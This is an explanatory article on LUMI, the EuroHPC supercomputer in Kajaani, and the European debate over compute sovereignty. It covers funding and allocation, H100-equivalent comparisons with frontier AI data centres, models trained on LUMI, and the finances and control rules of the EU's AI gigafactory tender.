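# LUMI and the European debate over independent AI computing power

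## LUMI and the case for publicly owned computing

LUMI is a publicly owned supercomputer in Kajaani, in northern Finland. European scientists and companies use it for climate simulation, medical research and, increasingly, artificial intelligence. It has become a test case in the debate over how much AI Europe can develop with its own computing power.

Training and running AI models takes large numbers of specialised chips. Many European organisations rent them from hyperscalers, the few companies that run cloud data centres on the largest scale. The three biggest, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are American. *Why Europe Needs Two Kinds of Digital Sovereignty* (Ballesteros, Laux and Lundblad, 2026) cites Synergy Research Group figures that put these three companies' share of European cloud infrastructure at around 65 to 70 per cent. LUMI offers some of the same computing power without relying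 on the hyperscalers, and the dispute is over how much independence that provides.

CSC – IT Center for Science, a non-profit Finnish company, runs LUMI. The Finnish state owns 70 per cent of CSC, and Finland's universities and other higher education institutions own the rest. In *Strategic viewpoints on Public Affairs*, Irina Kupiainen (2026), who directs CSC's EU affairs, reports that the company had about 670 employees and a turnover of €95 million in 2024.

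The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC) owns LUMI. The EU and participating states pool money through EuroHPC to buy supercomputers. The regulation that now governs it provides up to €3.08 billion from the EU budget if the participating states contribute at least as much. It also requires EuroHPC to place each supercomputer in an EU member state and entrust it to a hosting organisation there.

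### Who paid for LUMI and who may use it

LUMI had a budget of just over €202 million, half from the EU and half from a consortium of eleven countries (Ory, 2025, *European flagship supercomputer*). The countries are Belgium, Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Iceland, the Netherlands, Norway, Poland, Sweden and Switzerland (LUMI, *Get Started*). When LUMI opened in June 2022 on the site of a former paper mill, it was the third most powerful supercomputer in the world, according to Computer Weekly's *The inauguration of LUMI*.

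Under the rules in LUMI's *Resource allocation*, EuroHPC allocates half of the computing time through scientific peer review. The consortium countries divide the other half in proportion to what each paid, and each country distributes its portion under its own policies. Every project uses the same hardware under common scheduling rules, so a country's share consists of hours rather than dedicated chips. A small reserve, the "director's share", is kept for emergencies such as modelling an epidemic. Groups from outside Europe can take part only with European partners, and the lead researcher must work in the EU or an associated country.

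Companies are entitled to less computing time than academics. The allocation rules let industry use up to 20 per cent of EuroHPC's half, which would be a tenth of the machine, but Ory's presentation puts the figure at 20 per cent of LUMI's whole capacity. Firms in the consortium countries can also apply for time from the national shares.

Since April 2025, users have also been able to get access to LUMI through the LUMI AI Factory. An AI Factory combines a EuroHPC supercomputer with datasets, training, and advice on building and running models. EuroHPC is setting up 19 across Europe, and LUMI's is the largest. Start-ups, small and medium-sized firms and academic researchers use its services free, while large companies pay a fee, according to CSC's *LUMI AI Factory integrates computing, data, and AI talent*. LUMI's launch announcement lists computing packages in three sizes among the first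 thirteen services.

LUMI's most important part for AI is its partition of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic in training a model. The updated LUMI specification lists 2,978 nodes, or individual computers, each with four AMD MI250X chips, for a total of 11,912 chips. A separate partition has more than 262,000 conventional processor cores for work that does not suit GPUs. Because one AI chip may be several times as fast as another, analysts compare sites in H100-equivalents rather than by chip count. This unit expresses a chip's performance as a multiple of one H100, a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia.

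The LUMI consortium (2025) reported that by June 2025 nearly 7,000 people had used 140 million GPU-hours on LUMI, and that more than half of the machine's resources had gone to AI. It described demand for the GPUs as consistently high. The entire GPU partition would need to run nonstop for about sixteen months to supply that many hours. According to the timeline in Manninen's *Towards quantum-accelerated AI supercomputing with LUMI-AI*, the partition had by then been open to users for some thirty months. Maintenance and upgrades probably explain part of the difference, but the published totals do not show how much.

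### Four meanings of compute sovereignty

Officials who speak of "sovereignty" over computing power may mean who owns the machine, whose law governs it, who operates it, or who can cut off the supply of its parts. A machine can be sovereign in some of these senses but not all.

LUMI's ownership is straightforward. It belongs to EuroHPC, and no foreign company can acquire it unless public bodies decide to sell.

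LUMI is in Finland and a Finnish company runs it, so Finnish and EU law apply to the building, the operator and the data. American hyperscalers also have data centres in Europe and now market "sovereign cloud" services to European customers, but the companies are still subject to American law. Clingendael, a Dutch institute for international relations, argued in February 2026 that such services leave the fundamental risks intact, including coercion by the US government.

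Operation means daily control of the system, including administering it, admitting users and being able to switch it off. In Kajaani, this is the job of CSC, the public operator. Specialists from Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which built LUMI, and from AMD help users adapt their software, but they do not decide who gets computing time.

LUMI's supply is not independent, because HPE and AMD are both American. An embargo could stop spare parts, software updates and the next machine, though it would not remove the chips already in Kajaani. The objectives of EuroHPC's own regulation include a European industry "capable of autonomously producing computing technologies" and a supply chain with less risk of disruption. EuroHPC chose LUMI's supplier in 2020, before that regulation existed, but its newer machines are also far from the goal of autonomous production.

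### Three views of what Europe should build

The first view favours shared public machines. Its main advocates are the people who run them: Kupiainen and managing director Kimmo Koski at CSC; EuroHPC executive director Anders Jensen; and the heads of partner organisations such as Norway's Sigma2. In a position paper on the EU's digital targets, CSC (2025) called for fewer dependencies and stronger European capabilities, and asked the EU to build further data infrastructure within the EuroHPC framework.

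Others think such machines are too small for the task and want AI gigafactories, much larger industry-led sites from which the EU and its member states would buy computing time in advance. When the Council of the EU agreed to extend EuroHPC's mandate to cover gigafactories, Nicodemos Damianou, Cyprus's minister for research and innovation, said investment in AI infrastructure is "essential for boosting Europe's resilience, competitiveness, and sovereignty", according to EUbusiness' *EU Council paves way for creation of AI gigafactories*.

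The third view doubts both. Ballesteros and colleagues, writing for the Oxford Internet Institute, do not discuss LUMI, but their argument applies to it. They warn against "presentism", by which they mean spending money to catch up with yesterday's frontier. They argue that Europe should invest where no one has yet won, and suggest scientific AI, quantum technologies and fusion energy. The Next Web's *Europe has ordered a €388M AI supercomputer from its own state-owned champion* gives more practical reasons for scepticism: LUMI's successor will cost a fraction of a single hyperscaler campus, and an American company makes the accelerators at its core.

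The camps overlap, since EuroHPC owns the public machines and also runs the tender for the gigafactories. CSC supports the gigafactories' aims too. In a statement to the Finnish parliament, CSC (2025) said that the gigafactories could complement the AI Factories if Europe carried them out well. But it first wanted a more thorough assessment of their economics and business model, and it wanted strategic roles to stay in European hands.

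### The argument from CSC and its partners

In an essay for CSC, Koski and Kupiainen put less weight on the number of data centres and the power of the machines than on whether Europe has enough people with the right skills, whether its countries can work together, and who owns its data. They think Europe has done well on computing capacity, and they call EuroHPC a success story. "So we have capacity, but where is all our data", they ask, and who has control over it? Data supplies the content of AI models and much of their commercial value. If foreign platforms hold it, a European supercomputer secures only part of what Europe needs for AI.

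They conclude that Europe should be selective about data centres and favour those that strengthen European ownership of data and reduce lock-in, where a customer cannot leave a supplier without great expense. CSC went further in its response to an EU consultation on cloud and AI infrastructure. It asked for a clear preference for data centres that Europeans both own and operate, and it wanted to limit public incentives, such as electricity tax cuts, to operators that meet strategic criteria. In a January 2026 presentation, Kupiainen argued that the EU needs to identify which critical infrastructure and data must remain in public hands and which parts it can leave to commercial companies.

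CSC has an interest in the answer. In the same presentation, it says it wants the government programme that follows Finland's 2027 parliamentary elections to commit to continued national investment in supercomputing and data infrastructure. That is a reason to look at what public machines do in practice, which gives the case real support.

Access is the clearest advantage. Peer reviewers judge most applications to EuroHPC on their merits, and a start-up that qualifies for the AI Factory pays nothing, whereas a cloud company sells to those who can pay. Over 80 companies in Finland have used LUMI, including Gosta Labs, which has developed language models on it for writing patient records. Other projects would struggle to find a commercial sponsor. The Swedish Meteorological and Hydrological Institute, for example, has decades of weather observations on paper, and it used LUMI to work on a model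 that converts handwritten tables into data. Pekka Manninen, the director of the LUMI AI Factory, lists "democratize generative AI" among the machine's purposes, next to climate research and fusion modelling. When the EU moved to give AI more of EuroHPC's capacity, CSC supported the change but asked that other sciences keep their place.

Much of LUMI's appeal to its partner states is legal. In Sigma2's *Norway joins LUMI-AI, Europe's new AI supercomputer* (2026), Hildegunn Vada, the managing director of Sigma2, which provides Norway's national supercomputers, said that to use AI on its own terms, Norway needs "access to computing power that sits in Europe and follows European rules". Vada called this digital sovereignty in practice. The definition covers location and jurisdiction but not who makes the chips. A hospital or ministry with confidential records may reasonably worry more about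 a legal order to disclose its data than about a shortage of processors.

LUMI also builds expertise that stays in Europe when the hardware wears out. Each country in the LUMI consortium supplies one full-time expert to a shared support team, which runs a help desk, trains users and maintains the software. Between 2022 and 2025, the team and the suppliers' engineers took on sixteen projects to adapt scientific and AI programs to LUMI, including Megatron-LM, which is used to train large language models. Code written for Nvidia's chips does not automatically run at full speed on LUMI's AMD chips, and small firms seldom employ anyone who can fix that. For the AI Factory, Manninen (2025), in *Vision*, planned a service centre of about 100 people.

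A more specific argument for public ownership concerns language. CSC wants European language models so that Europeans control every step, from the choice of data to the values that developers train into the model. Its AI Factory offers recordings of spoken Finnish and of the Swedish spoken in Finland, along with an open European index of the web. A global company has little financial reason to serve a dialect with a few hundred thousand speakers well, but a public operator can treat that work as part of its duty. Developers have already trained open models for Finnish and other European languages on LUMI.

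CSC also claims a large financial return. Taloustutkimus, a Finnish research company, calculated that each euro put into CSC's national supercomputers and LUMI brought €25 to €37 in direct economic benefit between 2018 and 2023. A ratio that high depends heavily on how much of a discovery the analysts credit to the computer rather than the researchers. Even if the ratio is right, it only supports public spending on computing in general, because it would be the same whether or not Europe could manage without American suppliers.

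### LUMI-AI and what a small state gets

The last argument is that countries can jointly fund computers that none could afford alone. GÉANT's *LUMI AI Factory*, a contribution from CSC to the magazine of Europe's research networks, calls it a bold move for countries to invest in computers that may be located abroad. The current example is LUMI-AI, LUMI's successor.

On 31 August 2026, EuroHPC JU (2026) announced that it had signed a contract for LUMI-AI with Bull, a French manufacturer that the French state has owned since March. The €387.8 million price covers purchase, delivery, installation and maintenance. EuroHPC pays half, and Finland, Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, Norway and Poland pay the other half. EuroHPC will own the machine and CSC will house it in a new data centre in Kajaani, with deployment in the second half of 2027, according to CSC's *Bull selected to deliver LUMI-AI supercomputer,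 powering next-generation AI workloads and beyond*.

CSC expects ten times LUMI's capacity for AI but slightly less than twice its capacity for traditional scientific computing. The gap arises because recent chips have improved mostly at low-precision arithmetic, which is adequate for AI models but not for simulations of the climate or of molecules.

LUMI-AI should also be easier for companies to use. On a traditional supercomputer, users submit jobs to a queue and wait. AI developers often want a service that responds at once, and they may need to keep their data separate from other users'. Manninen's plans therefore divide the system into environments, some for queued jobs and some for interactive work.

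The contract is the largest item in the LUMI AI Factory's budget of over €612 million, which also pays for the service centre and an experimental quantum computer, LUMI-IQ. Manninen's launch presentation lists each party's contribution. The last column below converts these contributions into machine time, assuming that each party's share of the machine equals its share of the budget.

| Contributor | € million | Share of budget | Whole-machine days per year |
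|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 306.4 | 50.0% | 183 |
| Finland | 250.0 | 40.8% | 149 |
| Norway | 20.4 | 3.3% | 12 |
| Czechia | 11.0 | 1.8% | 7 |
| Denmark | 10.0 | 1.6% | 6 |
| Poland | 10.0 | 1.6% | 6 |
| Estonia | 5.0 | 0.8% | 3 |

The consortium countries share their half of the cost unevenly, with Finland paying more than four fifths of it. The consortium has also shrunk from eleven countries to six. Belgium, Iceland and Switzerland keep a looser link through support centres that EuroHPC calls AI Factory Antennas. The arrangement still looks good for the small contributors. Norway's €20.4 million buys just over 3 per cent of the machine, and Sigma2 says that this share has more computing power and storage than all of Olivia, Norway's most powerful supercomputer. Norwegian researchers can also compete for time from EuroHPC's half. Estonia contributes a quarter as much as Norway, and its scientists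 and companies keep the access they already have on LUMI, as UT HPC's *Estonia Secures Continued Access to World-Class Supercomputing Through Next-Generation LUMI* (2026) points out.

Neither country gets a machine under its own control. Norway's largest AI resource will stand in Finland, and a European body will own it. This still fits Vada's definition of sovereignty, which requires only that the computing power be in Europe and under European rules.

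## How far Europe's public machines lie behind the frontier labs

Sceptics of public computing argue that a supercomputer can stand in Europe and follow European rules but still be too small to build the most capable AI models. Those models come from companies with access to the largest clusters of chips, and no European government has bought anything of that size. A ministry or manufacturer that wants the best available model must therefore get it from one of those companies, regardless of who owns LUMI. On this view, public ownership gives Europe independence only in less capable models, and the gap is widening because private clusters grow faster than governments can buy machines.

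Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that the largest single AI site had the computing power of 80,000 H100s in August 2024 and 690,000 in March 2026. The largest in March was New Carlisle, an Amazon site in Indiana that Anthropic uses. It was still the largest by power capacity in November, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). By then its computing equipment could draw about 1,037 megawatts, more than the roughly 800 that the city of San Diego uses on average.

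New Carlisle has cost about $35 billion, according to an Epoch AI estimate reported by Tech Jacks Solutions. That is about eighty times the price of LUMI-AI. Epoch AI estimates that capital spending on AI across the industry is close to $1 trillion a year, and that OpenAI alone has access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent most of it from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. A lab can therefore reach the frontier without owning a data centre, if it can afford to rent one.

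Public procurement is slow by comparison. EuroHPC JU chose Kajaani, Finland, to host LUMI-AI in December 2024, opened the tender in May 2025 and signed the contract fifteen months later. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If that continues, the largest private site when LUMI-AI starts in the second half of 2027 will have at least eight times the capacity of the largest in December 2024.

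*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) reports that companies held about 80 per cent of the computing power in its dataset in 2025, up from 40 per cent in 2019. The United States had about 75 per cent and China 15 per cent, leaving about 10 per cent for Europe and the rest of the world. These shares are rough because the dataset covered only a fraction of the world's AI chips.

### Converting LUMI into H100s

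Comparing LUMI with these sites means converting its AMD chips into H100-equivalents. An annex to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) contains a method for this. It scores a chip in seven number formats, from 32-bit numbers down to 4-bit ones. Shorter numbers are less precise, but many chips process them faster. The score for each format is:

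P = 1 / (1 / (I × BW / f) + 1 / C)

C is the number of operations the chip performs per second in that format. BW is its memory bandwidth, the rate at which it reads data from memory. I is the number of operations per byte read, which EuroHPC sets at 0.125 for 32-bit numbers and doubles each time the length of the numbers halves. The constant f, set at 0.001, allows for chips reusing data they have already fetched. P is always lower than both C and the memory term, so fast arithmetic cannot fully make up for slow memory. EuroHPC multiplies each P by a weight, adds the results and divides the total by 501.08, the H100's score.

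The calculation can be checked on the H100. Nvidia lists the chip's bandwidth as 3.35 terabytes per second and its 16-bit speed as 1,979 trillion operations per second. That speed assumes the chip skips zeros in the data; the ordinary rate is half that, 989.5 trillion. With I at 0.25, the memory term is 0.25 × 3.35 / 0.001, or 837.5 trillion, and P for the 16-bit format is 453.6. Repeating the steps for the other formats gives a weighted total of 501.8, within 0.2 per cent of EuroHPC's figure.

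AMD lists a bandwidth of 3.2768 terabytes per second and a 16-bit speed of 383 trillion operations per second for LUMI's MI250X. The table below compares the two chips, with speeds in trillions of operations per second. INT formats hold whole numbers, and FP formats can also hold fractions. BF16 is a variant of FP16.

| Format | Weight | H100 speed | H100 score (P) | MI250X speed | MI250X score (P) |
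|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 0.05 | 67 | 57.8 | 47.9 | 42.9 |
| FP16 and BF16 | 0.175 each | 989.5 | 453.6 | 383 | 261.0 |
| INT8 | 0.1875 | 1,979 | 907.2 | 383 | 310.4 |
| FP8 | 0.1875 | 1,979 | 907.2 | none | 0 |
| INT4 | 0.1125 | none | 0 | 383 | 342.9 |
| FP4 | 0.1125 | none | 0 | none | 0 |
| Weighted total | | | 501.8 | | 190.3 |

The MI250X's total of 190.3 makes it worth 0.38 of an H100. Almost 39 points come from INT4, which helps with running compressed models but hardly with training. Without INT4, the total falls to 151.7, or 0.30 of an H100. LUMI's 11,912 chips are therefore worth roughly 3,600 to 4,500 H100s. By this measure, New Carlisle was 150 to 190 times as large in March 2026.

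Weak support for 8-bit formats accounts for much of the MI250X's low score. Two thirds of the H100's score comes from these formats, which it runs twice as fast as 16-bit ones. *AMD Instinct MI300X Generative AI Accelerator and Platform Architecture* (Smith, 2024) shows that the MI250X has no FP8 and processes INT8 no faster than FP16. If EuroHPC counted only 32-bit and 16-bit formats, the MI250X would be worth 0.58 of an H100 and LUMI about 6,900 H100s. Even on that generous measure, LUMI has one per cent of New Carlisle's computing power.

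The formula also leaves out the speed of the links between chips, which matters when developers spread a large model over hundreds of chips. *The LUMI Architecture*, a set of training notes for LUMI's users, puts each MI250X's links to its neighbours at 250 gigabytes per second in each direction, compared with 450 for an H100. LUMI may therefore be further behind on the largest training jobs than its score suggests.

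### JUPITER and LUMI-AI

Europe's most powerful public machine for AI is JUPITER, in Jülich in western Germany. EuroHPC JU estimates its capacity at around 24,000 H100-equivalents and uses it as the benchmark for the gigafactories, which must eventually be at least three times as large. JUPITER is five to seven times as powerful as LUMI, but in March it had only 3.5 per cent of New Carlisle's capacity. It accounts for about 0.1 per cent of the world total, based on the 20.2 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* counts as sold by the end of 2025.

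LUMI-AI is harder to compare because CSC promises ten times LUMI's "AI capacity" without defining the term. A tenfold increase in computing power would mean 36,000 to 45,000 H100-equivalents, well ahead of JUPITER. Volker Rißka wrote in ComputerBase, a German technology site, that the figure referred to inference (running a finished model) and that the partners had not disclosed final numbers.

The specifications of LUMI-AI's chip, the MI430X, suggest that the gain for training will be smaller. AMD rates the chip at 288 trillion operations per second in 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulations need, and 9,200 trillion in the 4-bit format FP4. LUMI's theoretical 64-bit peak is about 530 quadrillion operations per second, according to Fame Systems' *Lumi-AI* (2026). Doubling that would take around 3,700 MI430X chips, which in FP4 would be seven or eight times as fast as LUMI is in 16-bit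 formats. But developers still do much of their training in formats longer than FP4, and chips are slower in those. The number of chips is not public, so this is only an estimate, but it suggests that 36,000 to 45,000 is an upper limit.

EuroHPC and CSC chose AMD's MI430X, which suits their mix of users. It gives priority to scientific precision, while AMD sells the MI455X for training and running frontier AI, as TechRadar's *AMD says the MI430X is the fastest FP64 GPU ever built* explains. A lab that wanted only to train large language models would probably have bought the MI455X.

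### What LUMI could train

The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. LUMI's chips have a combined peak of 4.56 × 10^18 operations per second in 16-bit formats, or about 3.5 × 10^25 operations over 90 days. In practice, training reaches perhaps 30 to 40 per cent of the peak, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. That range is a reasonable assumption for LUMI, which reached 2.35 × 10^18 operations per second, about half its peak, on a benchmark that mixes high and low precision. The whole machine could perform between 1.1 and 1.4 × 10^25 useful operations in 90 days.

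*Power & grid demand*, which republishes Epoch AI's estimates, lists about 5 × 10^26 operations for xAI's Grok 4, 4 × 10^26 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and 6 × 10^25 for GPT-5. LUMI would need nine to twelve years to match the training run for Grok 4 and 13 to 18 months to match the one for GPT-5.

The same calculation for JUPITER weakens the sceptics' case a little. In 90 days, JUPITER could on paper perform roughly 5.5 to 7.4 × 10^25 operations, about as many as the estimate for training GPT-5. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and OpenAI has released stronger models since. A lab also needs computing power for experiments before a final run and for serving its users afterwards. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projects that the largest training run two years ahead will use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents, a hundred times JUPITER's capacity.

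One developer could not have LUMI to itself for 90 days. That would take 25.7 million GPU-hours, almost a fifth of what LUMI's users had consumed by June 2025. More than 3,000 projects share the machine, and EuroHPC and the consortium countries each control only part of its time. Under the cost shares for LUMI-AI, Finland will have the equivalent of 149 whole-machine days a year and Norway twelve. A 90-day run would use 60 per cent of Finland's annual allowance and far exceed Norway's.

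The owners could agree to make an exception, but EuroHPC JU intends LUMI-AI mainly for start-ups and smaller firms. Manninen's comparison of user needs lists running one job across the full system under traditional scientific computing, and dividing the system into small instances under AI. Small instances suit hundreds of companies adapting models, but dividing the system this way rules out competing with OpenAI.

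### The models that came out of Kajaani

The best-known model from LUMI is Poro 34B, which the Finnish company Silo AI, since bought by AMD, developed with the University of Turku and other partners. It has 34 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The developers trained it on a trillion tokens, or fragments of text, in Finnish, English and programming languages. By a standard rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, this took about 2 × 10^23 operations. Training Grok 4 took about 2,400 times as many. LUMI could have trained Poro in under two days using all its chips, but the team used 512 of them, about 4 per cent, for much longer.

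Luukkonen and colleagues (2024) reported in *Poro 34B and the Blessing of Multilinguality* that Poro was substantially better in Finnish than earlier models and competitive in English with open models of its class. There is too little Finnish text online to train a large model on Finnish alone, so the team repeated the Finnish material several times and added English, which also improved the model's Finnish. Poro was an advance for a language with about five million speakers, but it did not rival the strongest general models of its time.

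Several of the same developers later made Viking, a family of models for the Nordic languages with 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters. The Latvian company Tilde trained TildeOpen, a 30-billion-parameter model for European languages, after winning 2 million GPU-hours in a European Commission competition, as much as LUMI's entire GPU partition provides in one week. OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of about twenty European universities, companies and computing centres that includes CSC, is working on open models for all the EU's official languages.

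These projects are small partly because of how the owners divide LUMI's time. Meta's Llama 3 70B, a leading open model of 2024, was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. By the same rule of thumb, its training took thirty times as many operations as Poro's. LUMI could have performed them in six to eight weeks if one project had had the whole machine. LUMI's hardware is too limited to produce a model like Grok 4, but hardware does not fully explain why Europe's public models trailed the best open ones in 2024. The allocation of computing time also contributed, as presumably did the data and the size of the teams.

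### Work that needs less than the frontier

Supporters of public computing can accept these figures and still reject the sceptics' conclusion, because most organisations do not train frontier models. They adapt an existing model to their own data, run it, or do research on smaller ones, which takes far less computing power. Fine-tuning, for example, continues a finished model's training on specialised material. Training a 34-billion-parameter model on another billion tokens takes about 2 × 10^20 operations, a thousandth of Poro's original run. Four of LUMI's 2,978 nodes could do it in little more than a day.

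LUMI can also run a very large model if the developer has published its weights, the parameters learned in training. A user's report, alphai.cz's *Now we are famous in Finland too* (2026), describes an attempt to run GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with 753 billion parameters, on a single LUMI node. At full precision the weights would need about 1.5 terabytes of memory, three times what a node's GPUs have. The author used a version compressed to roughly 4.5 bits per parameter, which takes up 435 gigabytes and fits in the node's 512 gigabytes of GPU memory. Only about 40 billion of the parameters are active for each token, which keeps the computation manageable.

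The same report also shows how much skill this takes. In June, alphai.cz had tested a smaller model, GLM-4.7-Flash, which scored 38 points. On LUMI, with different software and more precise weights, the score fell to 9, and at one point the model got stuck and produced 15,000 tokens of a number sequence. The author concluded that the result depends on the software and its settings as well as the weights. A small firm without specialists could easily blame the model or the machine for a low score, so the support staff at an AI Factory may be worth as much to it as the free GPU-hours.

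Open-weight models have made the reply to the sceptics much stronger than it was when Poro appeared. Public machines still bring independence "only in lesser models", as the sceptics claim, but the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, now trail the best closed ones by months rather than years. A European hospital that can run one on a public machine gives up little capability for many purposes, and no foreign company sees its records.

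If every node on LUMI ran its own compressed copy of GLM-5.2, there would be fewer than 3,000 copies and no room for any other work. That might be enough for researchers and some public agencies, but hardly for the everyday AI use of a whole continent.

CSC wants Europeans to control every step of a model's development, which they cannot do if they rely on Chinese models. A user who downloads GLM-5.2 controls where it runs and can fine-tune it, but its Chinese developer has already chosen the data and trained its values into it. Nobody can take back weights that a European centre has stored, but the developer can keep the next version closed, and LUMI could not train an equally good replacement.

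## The AI gigafactories and who would control them

Advocates of AI gigafactories accept that Europe's public machines are too small to train the most capable models. They conclude that Europe needs private capital, because no public budget will pay for large enough sites. EuroHPC JU estimates that one gigafactory will cost at least €4–5 billion. At that price, seven would cost €28–35 billion, or nine to eleven times what EuroHPC's regulation provides from the EU budget.

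Private investors have that kind of money, but they hesitate to put it into a site with no customers. A bank will lend more, and at a lower interest rate, against a signed contract than against a sales forecast. Governments can provide that contract by agreeing to buy computing time before construction starts. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* describes these purchases as "a strong public anchor for the much larger private investment".

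The plan also moves risk from taxpayers to investors. The public owners of LUMI-AI will bear the loss if it becomes outdated sooner than expected. A gigafactory's consortium pays for the building and the chips itself, and public payments begin only once the site has passed a technical audit and is ready to operate. The consortium must also sell most of its capacity to customers who could go elsewhere, which gives it a reason to keep the hardware modern and the service easy to use.

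The bidders also appeal to trust. In *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*, Stan (2026) quotes Nokia's head of government relations, Mikko Hautala, as saying that "Europe's AI ambitions depend on infrastructure it can trust". On this view, industry can provide both scale and European control.

### From InvestAI to the tender

The European Commission announced the gigafactories in February 2025 as part of InvestAI, its initiative to raise money for AI. The Commission planned up to five sites with about 100,000 advanced chips each. A government paper to the Finnish Parliament put their total cost at up to €20 billion.

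EuroHPC then invited companies to express interest by 20 June 2025. In slides from that stage, it proposed either grants of up to 35 per cent of the cost of the computing equipment or guaranteed purchases. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen called the response "overwhelming" that September, but the expressions of interest were not binding.

EuroHPC's existing rules were not designed for such sites. In July 2025 the Commission proposed an amendment, published by the Council of the EU, arguing that co-investment would let companies and researchers develop the next generation of AI models in Europe. The amendment became Regulation 2026/150 in January 2026. EuroHPC had hoped to open the official call by the end of 2025 but opened it on 30 July 2026. By then the plan had grown to seven sites, and EuroHPC had chosen purchases over grants.

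### Seven sites in two sizes

The tender has two lots, one for medium-sized and one for large sites. Each site would grow in two phases. The table gives the minimum size of a site and the most the EU would pay for computing time there.

| | Lot 1, per site | Lot 2, per site | All seven sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Phase 1, H100-equivalents | 25,000 | 40,000 | 220,000 |
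| Phase 2, H100-equivalents | 75,000 | 100,000 | 600,000 |
| Phase 2, power for computing | 120 MW | 150 MW | 930 MW |
| Phase 1, EU money | €100 million | €200 million | €1 billion |
| Phase 2, EU money | €400 million | €800 million | €4 billion |

The minimum of 100,000 chips now applies only to Lot 2, although some press reports still give that figure for every site. The seven sites together would have 25 times JUPITER's capacity, but less than Amazon's New Carlisle site alone had in March 2026.

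Bidders may build more, and EuroHPC gives them extra points for it. A Lot 1 bid gets 5 points for 25,000 H100-equivalents in phase 1 and 25 points for 50,000. The 120-megawatt power requirement also leaves room for growth. EuroHPC expects the first 25,000 H100-equivalents to need 15 to 30 megawatts, and at that rate 120 megawatts would supply 100,000 to 200,000. However, the EU will not raise its maximum payment for a larger site.

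Phase 2 is much less certain than phase 1. *EU launches €30B push to build 7 massive AI data centers* (Haeck, 2026) gives the plan's headline value as €30 billion, but the EU has committed only €1 billion of its own money. The other €4 billion depends on the EU budget for 2028 to 2034 and on a successor to EuroHPC. Without that money, a Lot 1 consortium could stop at 25,000 H100-equivalents, about the size of JUPITER. Europe would then have more machines of a kind it already has, but in private hands.

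A consortium may take up to 18 months after signing to open phase 1. If it signs in mid-2027, the site may not open until the end of 2028. Phase 2 can take another 12 months from when the new money becomes available.

### One site's finances

EuroHPC and the participating states will buy computing time at an agreed price for five years, an arrangement known as off-take. The EU's payments may not exceed 17 per cent of the cost of the computing equipment, and the states must at least match them. This equipment includes chips, storage, networks, cooling for the computers and essential software. The consortium pays for the building, the electricity and the staff.

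Suppose a Lot 1 consortium installs 50,000 H100-equivalents in phase 1 to get full marks for size. At an assumed €12,000 each, the equipment costs €600 million. That price is slightly above what LUMI-AI will cost per H100-equivalent if it reaches its tenfold target. Seventeen per cent of €600 million is €102 million, so the EU can pay its full €100 million, and the host state adds another €100 million. A consortium that installed only the minimum of 25,000 would spend €300 million and could get no more than €51 million from the EU.

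The larger site would receive €200 million over five years, or €40 million a year. This is a third of the equipment's €600 million cost, which investors must raise before the first payment arrives. At an interest rate of 8 per cent, the five payments are worth about €160 million on the day the site opens, or 27 per cent of the equipment's cost. The consortium must earn the rest, its running costs and any profit from other customers.

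The public's share of computing time depends on the price. At an assumed €1 per H100-equivalent hour, €40 million buys 40 million hours, about 9 per cent of what the site can supply in a year. At half that price, the share would be 18 per cent. Private customers would still use most of the site, whereas companies are entitled to at most a fifth of the time on LUMI.

The public buyers' nine per cent of a large site can still be useful. If they used a year's share of hours all at once, they would fill the whole site for 33 days. At the efficiency assumed for LUMI, the site could perform 4.3 to 5.7 × 10^25 operations in that time, slightly fewer than the estimate for training GPT-5 and about four times what LUMI could perform in 90 days. EuroHPC asks consortia to make room for such training runs, but only "on a best-efforts basis", so a consortium with other customers under contract could decline.

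Glenn Lockwood, who writes about supercomputing, notes that the consortium must cover 66 per cent of the capital cost and all the operating costs, so he thinks the gigafactories look more like a public subsidy for private enterprise than a traditional EU-funded resource. The budget section of EuroHPC's tender is headed "State aid budget available", which gives his view some support.

Whether the payments amount to a subsidy depends on price and use. If governments pay the market price for hours they need, they are ordinary customers, and the consortium mainly gains certainty. EuroHPC expects volume discounts and scores bids partly on price, so it may well pay less than the market rate. But it guarantees its purchases for five years. If researchers and public agencies do not use the hours, or if prices fall faster than the contract allows for, taxpayers bear the loss.

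### European operators and foreign customers

EuroHPC defines sovereignty for this tender as the EU's ability to master key technologies and keep "autonomous control and oversight" of the sites. Each consortium must appoint a coordinator effectively controlled by EU member states, their nationals or companies under their control. The coordinator must lead the project, not merely administer it. EuroHPC's test of control covers vetoes, board seats and commercial or financial dependence as well as majority ownership.

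The site must be in an EU member state and under its jurisdiction. Data from its core operations must stay in the EU, out of reach of foreign courts and security agencies. Staff of the coordinator or the hosting entity (the company that runs the site) must do the critical technical work inside the EU. Consortia may not subcontract that work to companies established outside the EU. They should also have European-controlled cloud and AI software running within four years of opening, but they don't have to use European chips.

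These rules still leave foreign companies a good deal of room. American firms may join a consortium but not coordinate it. In December 2025 a Portuguese minister confirmed that Nvidia was part of the consortium preparing the country's bid for a site at Sines, according to ECO News' *Government sees investment in AI gigafactory double to €8 billion* (2025). EuroHPC requires European control only of the coordinator. The hosting entity need only be established in a member state, so a foreign company's European subsidiary could apparently fill that role if it showed that foreign law would not reach the core of the site.

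The sovereignty rules make their broadest exception for anchor customers, companies that rent a large part of a site and so make its revenue more secure. EuroHPC names hyperscalers as an example. Anchor customers may keep "operational autonomy" over the capacity they rent and the services they sell from it, and the sovereignty conditions need not apply to those services. The consortium must still prevent data from leaking elsewhere in the facility. The rules set no limit on how much of a site anchor customers may rent.

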